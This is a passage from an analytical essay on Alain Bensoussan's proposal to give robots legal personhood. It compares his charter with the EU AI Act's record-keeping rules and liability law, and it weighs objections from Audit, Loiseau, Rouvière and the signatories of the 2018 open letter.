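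The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is the closest comparison for the charter's rules on records. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. If these rules covered the nursing home's robot, the log would still exist on day forty. The charter's records would be more detailed, since they would cover every operation,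 not only relevant events.

The periods for keeping documents are harder to rank, because the charter's depends on how long the robot works. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* describes a duty to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The charter would require documents to be kept for seventeen years if a robot worked for twelve, but for only seven if it was scrapped after two.

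The Act is much stricter than the charter about serious incidents because it requires the provider to report them to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of fifteen days, which falls to ten if someone has died and to two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The charter's private inventory would still include some near misses that the Act doesn't require anyone to report.

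None of this yet helps someone injured by a robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, including those on logs and incident reports, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Many robots that move around among people will count as machinery, but medical devices and toys have their own product laws and remain under the AI Act.

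Until then, manufacturers can follow the technical standards for the AI Act, but according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one had come out, on quality management. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to leaving workers in this position. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The brake never engages, and no record exists to show the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

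## The argument for robot personhood and the objections to it

Bensoussan's case for the robot person starts from the way robots learn. He made it in pieces, across books, columns and interviews, but it comes down to five steps:

1. A robot that learns behaves in ways that its maker, owner and user don't fully determine.
2. This leeway is a kind of freedom.
3. When such a robot causes damage, lawyers therefore struggle to say who must pay under existing law.
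4. The law already treats companies, and even some rivers, as persons.
5. Lawmakers can therefore create a robot person, and should.

Audit, one of Bensoussan's critics, offers a good test case, in which a robot looks after an old woman at home. One evening it detects that she is dangerously dehydrated. The tap is dry and there is no water in the fridge, so the robot goes to the shop where she usually sends it. The shop is closed, so it looks up the opening hours of others online and heads for the nearest one. Nobody programmed or ordered this trip. Suppose that on the way the robot knocks a cyclist off his bike, and his injuries cost him €300,000.

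### Learning and freedom

The claim about learning is sound. Bruno Maisonnier, the founder of Aldebaran, wrote in a passage quoted by Corval that a robot's behaviour will come from what the manufacturer built in, its own experiences with people, and what it learns from other robots. He asked who would then be "morally" responsible, and thought it would probably be nobody.

Bensoussan's inference from leeway to freedom is much weaker. In his 2015 interview with *Recueil Dalloz*, he said that if a robot can be its own legislator, even within limits that humans set, nobody can deny that it has some freedom, however small.

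Audit replies that imitating freedom is different from being free. The care robot chose its route and its shop, but it had no plans of its own. It went looking for water because people had built it to look after her. He recalls a BBC documentary in which monkeys gathered round a robot baby monkey that had fallen and stopped moving, as if mourning it. He suggests that people who want to give robots rights are letting a machine fool them in the same way.

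A dog is a simpler example. Nobody fully determines what it does, and it has wishes of its own, yet French law doesn't treat it as a person. If it bites someone, its owner has to pay, even if the dog had escaped.

Bensoussan could answer that he wants only as much legal status as the robot's freedom justifies. In their 2015 book, he and Jérémy Bensoussan proposed a sliding scale that moves freer robots away from property law and towards rules closer to those for humans. Audit finds it surprising that the charter doesn't use this scale. Its one right protects stored data, which has nothing to do with how freely the robot decides. Audit seems right, since a robot that decides almost nothing could still hold a family's medical records.

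### Who pays under existing law

Audit, who finished his article in December 2020 and posted it in 2024, concludes that under French law a victim such as the cyclist can always turn to the robot's owner, because the law presumes that the owner of a thing controls it. The owner can escape liability by proving that someone else had taken over the robot's use, direction and control. This test is hard to apply if a care company owns the robot and rents it to the old woman, because the company may argue that she was using it even though she was in bed and had given no order.

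On Audit's reading, the manufacturer would often avoid liability too. He thought nobody could legitimately expect a robot that learns to be as safe as one that doesn't, so a manufacturer should be liable for learned behaviour only if it could have foreseen the danger and blocked it. The EU has since taken the opposite approach in its Product Liability Directive of 2024, which requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. If the robot were new enough to fall under the directive, the cyclist would therefore have a better claim against the manufacturer than Audit expected. The gap that worried Bensoussan is thus smaller than it was when he wrote the charter.

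Bensoussan conceded in 2015 that existing law could deal with most robots then in use. In Lexing's *De la coopération homme-robot à la « robohumanité »* (2019), a column for Planète Robots, he wrote that lawyers could settle some matters, such as the division of liability between manufacturers, by adapting familiar rules. But he also wrote that once robots gained freedom through learning, the law would have to follow.

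By 2021 Bensoussan was replying that rules of this kind are arbitrary. He told Rozenfeld that a French ordinance of April 2021 made the manufacturer responsible while a car drove itself, even though the car was acting on its own. He compared this with parents' liability for their children and said that arbitrary law could not last long. However, the ordinance concerns criminal liability, and road-accident victims claim compensation under a separate law of 1985. The comparison also undermines his prediction, since French parents have been liable for their children under the Civil Code since 1804.

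### Companies, idols and rivers

Lawmakers can make a legal person out of something that isn't human. In *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité*, the law professor Frédéric Rouvière (2018) mentions an Indian idol that went to court to recover property, and a London court that accepted an appeal in the name of the god Shiva against a company that had acquired a statuette of him. Bolivia gave legal personality to nature in 2010.

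Bensoussan prefers to argue for robot personhood by comparing robots to rivers. In his 2020 interview with Planète Robots, he pointed out that New Zealand and India had granted legal personhood to some of their rivers, and said he found it hard to imagine that robots could have fewer rights than a river. He admitted that it is difficult to convince people with this argument.

A 2017 New Zealand Act made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. Audit observes that laws like this mainly recognise what a people believes, and that legal convenience is secondary. Bensoussan, by contrast, wants robots to be legal persons largely for convenience, so that victims are compensated. The river also has two guardians, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the government, who must act in its interests, whereas the charter would let a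 manufacturer represent its own robot.

The company is a better precedent because it also exists for practical reasons. But Bensoussan told *Recueil Dalloz* that the reasons for creating robot persons need not match those for creating companies. If so, companies show only that a robot person is possible, and he still has to explain why anyone should want one.

In a 2018 article, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau called the legal personality of robots a "legal monstrosity". According to Rouvière's summary, Loiseau finds it contradictory to treat the same object as both a person and a thing, and suspects that supporters' real motive is to bring robots into a kind of humanity. He fears that the law would end up ranking persons by their technological perfection.

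Rouvière adds a reason why robots differ from idols. When a lawyer speaks for a statuette, everyone can see that its legal personality is a fiction. A robot already imitates human actions, so people might take its legal personality as fact, which would make further claims easier to argue. He imagines robots demanding moderate wear, careful maintenance and a reasonable working life.

Companies have been legal persons for two centuries and hardly anyone thinks they are human, which partly answers this slippery-slope argument. But companies have also gained some fundamental rights, one of the trends that worry Loiseau.

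### What the robot's own money would do

If lawmakers grant robots personhood anyway, the care robot could owe the cyclist €300,000 while having only €20,000 in capital. Audit describes two possible outcomes, neither of which helps Bensoussan's case.

If the cyclist can claim only the robot's capital, he loses €280,000 because the robot is a person. Limited companies protect their investors in this way, and the people who put money into the robot would expect the same protection. If the cyclist can instead claim from the people on the charter's ranked list, he may recover the full amount, but those people would have owed it even if the robot were not a person. The stated reason for making the robot liable was that holding those people responsible was unfair or impossible.

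Insurance has the same problem. If the robot pays a premium of €2,000 a year out of its €20,000 capital, the money runs out after ten years and the cover ends. If the owner pays the premium, it would be simpler to make the owner liable.

Bensoussan's 2021 no-fault scheme would compensate the cyclist. But Bensoussan modelled it on French motor insurance, which already compensates pedestrians without making the car a legal person.

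Audit would make the owner liable for learned behaviour that the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen, and would not let the owner pass this liability to a user. He chooses the owner because a register can identify one, whereas it may be hard to establish who was benefiting from the robot when an accident happened. He would add compulsory insurance for owners and a fund, financed mainly by manufacturers, for victims who would otherwise go uncompensated. In practice he and Bensoussan disagree about much less than the word "person" suggests, since Bensoussan also wants a register and compulsory insurance and once proposed a fund.

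Some supporters also argue that legal personality would make the arrival of robots in society calmer and more predictable. Audit answers that a rule making owners pay is just as predictable, and that calling a robot a person might frighten people. He thinks the question of personality would be worth asking again if a machine one day seemed conscious. That would be a different argument from Bensoussan's, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

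### The European Parliament's electronic person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. The last option was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status.

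Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the report behind the resolution, later played down the idea. Audit quotes her as saying that it wasn't the first proposal in the text, that the robot would not become a person, and that the status would resemble a company's. A company is a person in law, so she presumably meant that nobody wanted to treat robots like human beings. Audit also notes that another paragraph of the resolution rules out any limit on the damages victims can recover. It is hard to see how a robot paying from its own funds could meet that condition.

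The Parliament's annexed charter on robotics contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the licences, designers should build in kill switches and tools for tracing what a robot did, and users may not turn a robot into a weapon. Bensoussan's charter covers similar ground in its articles on records, emergency stops and illegal use, and both texts are soft law. But the Parliament's charter gives robots no rights and doesn't mention electronic persons.

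Bensoussan may have influenced Delvaux. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher, told the journalist Grégory Aimar that he did, and several of Corval's interviewees saw the influence of the two Bensoussans in the resolution. Neither account cites a document. The timing is plausible, since the Bensoussans' book came out in 2015, but Delvaux could have come across the idea elsewhere. The American jurist Lawrence Solum had published a long article on legal personality for AI in 1992. Bensoussan said in 2020 that the Parliament had endorsed his idea, but it had only asked for the idea to be considered.

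### The open letter and Bensoussan's reply

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose the electronic person. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* quotes them as calling the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By the time the letter appeared in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots*, 220 people had signed it.

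The signatories denied that liability for damage by robots was impossible to prove, and thought that supporters overestimated what even the best robots could do. Learning systems have improved a great deal since, so the second point carries less weight now. The letter also went through three possible models for a robot's legal status:

- **A human being.** The robot would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would clash with human rights. Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia the previous October.
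- **A company.** A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **A trust**, in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit. This would still need a human trustee and would not settle who was liable.

The point about companies does not fully apply to Bensoussan's charter, because he gives every robot a legal representative. But directors decide what their company does, whereas the care robot's representative would only deal with the consequences of a trip the robot had chosen to make. If the representative did control the robot, there would be little reason to call the robot free.

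Bensoussan answered in July 2018, in Planète Robots' *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, where he mistakenly attributed the idea to the Commission. He denied that the new status would make machines the equals of humans or excuse manufacturers from liability, but he didn't explain how he would prevent either. He listed things that AI could do, such as painting a Rembrandt, beating a Go champion and finding cancers that doctors miss, and argued that a robot's legal category should match its abilities. Ability is a strange test, since a newborn baby is a legal person but can do almost nothing, and being better than everyone at arithmetic doesn't make a pocket calculator a legal person.

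Bensoussan's denial about equality also became harder to accept in 2020, when he told Planète Robots that robot persons should have rights and obligations that would make them more or less like natural persons, the legal term for human beings. This statement is strong evidence for Loiseau's argument.

Ganascia's objection, made in the interview with Aimar, is more practical. He accepts that Bensoussan wants to help victims and that Bensoussan doesn't claim robots are conscious. But he thinks investigators must trace an accident back to the human who can correct the error, and that making the robot a legal person would hinder this. In the same interview, the lawyer Pascal Alix calls the proposed status a screen between the victim and the company that designed the robot.

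The charter partly answers this objection by requiring records for reconstructing accidents. An insurer that has paid the cyclist €300,000 also has a strong reason to find out whether the manufacturer was at fault. The danger is greater if the robot's own small fund pays and the claim ends there, because nobody has much reason to investigate.

### What roboticists told Corval

In loosely structured interviews in 2019, Corval presented eight roboticists and theorists with arguments for robot rights. All of them, even Jérôme Monceau, who was more open to the idea than the others, defended a firm distinction between humans and machines. Most feared that raising the status of robots would lower that of people.

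Several interviewees also worried that robot rights would restrict what owners may do with their property. They wanted to see a clear public benefit first, and asked why, without one, religious objects or works of art should not have rights too. This is a better argument against people who would ban cruelty to robots than against Bensoussan, whose charter still lets owners smash their robots.

They also asked who would benefit. Manufacturers might escape liability, and the people promoting robot rights could gain publicity and recognition as experts. Some interviewees conceded that the subject gave them a chance to talk to the public about more important questions in robotics.

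Eight French specialists are a small sample. Two of the people Corval names, Nathalie Nevejans and the roboticist Raja Chatila, had signed the open letter, so their opposition is no surprise. But Corval reaches a similar conclusion from his own reading of the texts. He finds the charter's protection of robots vague and symbolic, and he doubts the need for legal constructions that duplicate existing law.

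### After 2020

In the September–October 2020 issue of Planète Robots, Bensoussan said that fewer and fewer people opposed the robot person. The European Parliament, whose support he had just claimed, adopted a resolution on AI liability on 20 October 2020 stating that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems carry insurance and pay for damage even without proof of fault. Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI in a second resolution that day, on intellectual property, partly because of the effect on human creators.

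Bensoussan still held this view in June 2021, when he told Rozenfeld that robots would certainly have some equivalent of legal personality within ten years. He thought the Commission's draft AI Act was useful but incomplete, and he would have started with a charter of robotics, closer to what the Parliament had proposed. More than half of the ten years have passed, and neither France nor the EU has given robots legal personality. The AI Act and the 2024 directive both place their duties on people and companies.

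The wider debate is often more about what machines are than about who pays. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Corval discusses, argue that an AI with no relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar moral consideration. The American jurist Christina Mulligan would let victims punish a robot, even by destroying it, because this might give them satisfaction. On the other side, Slama noted in 2019 that giving robots rights alarmed conservative Christians, as well as civil lawyers who feared it would weaken the distinction between persons and things.
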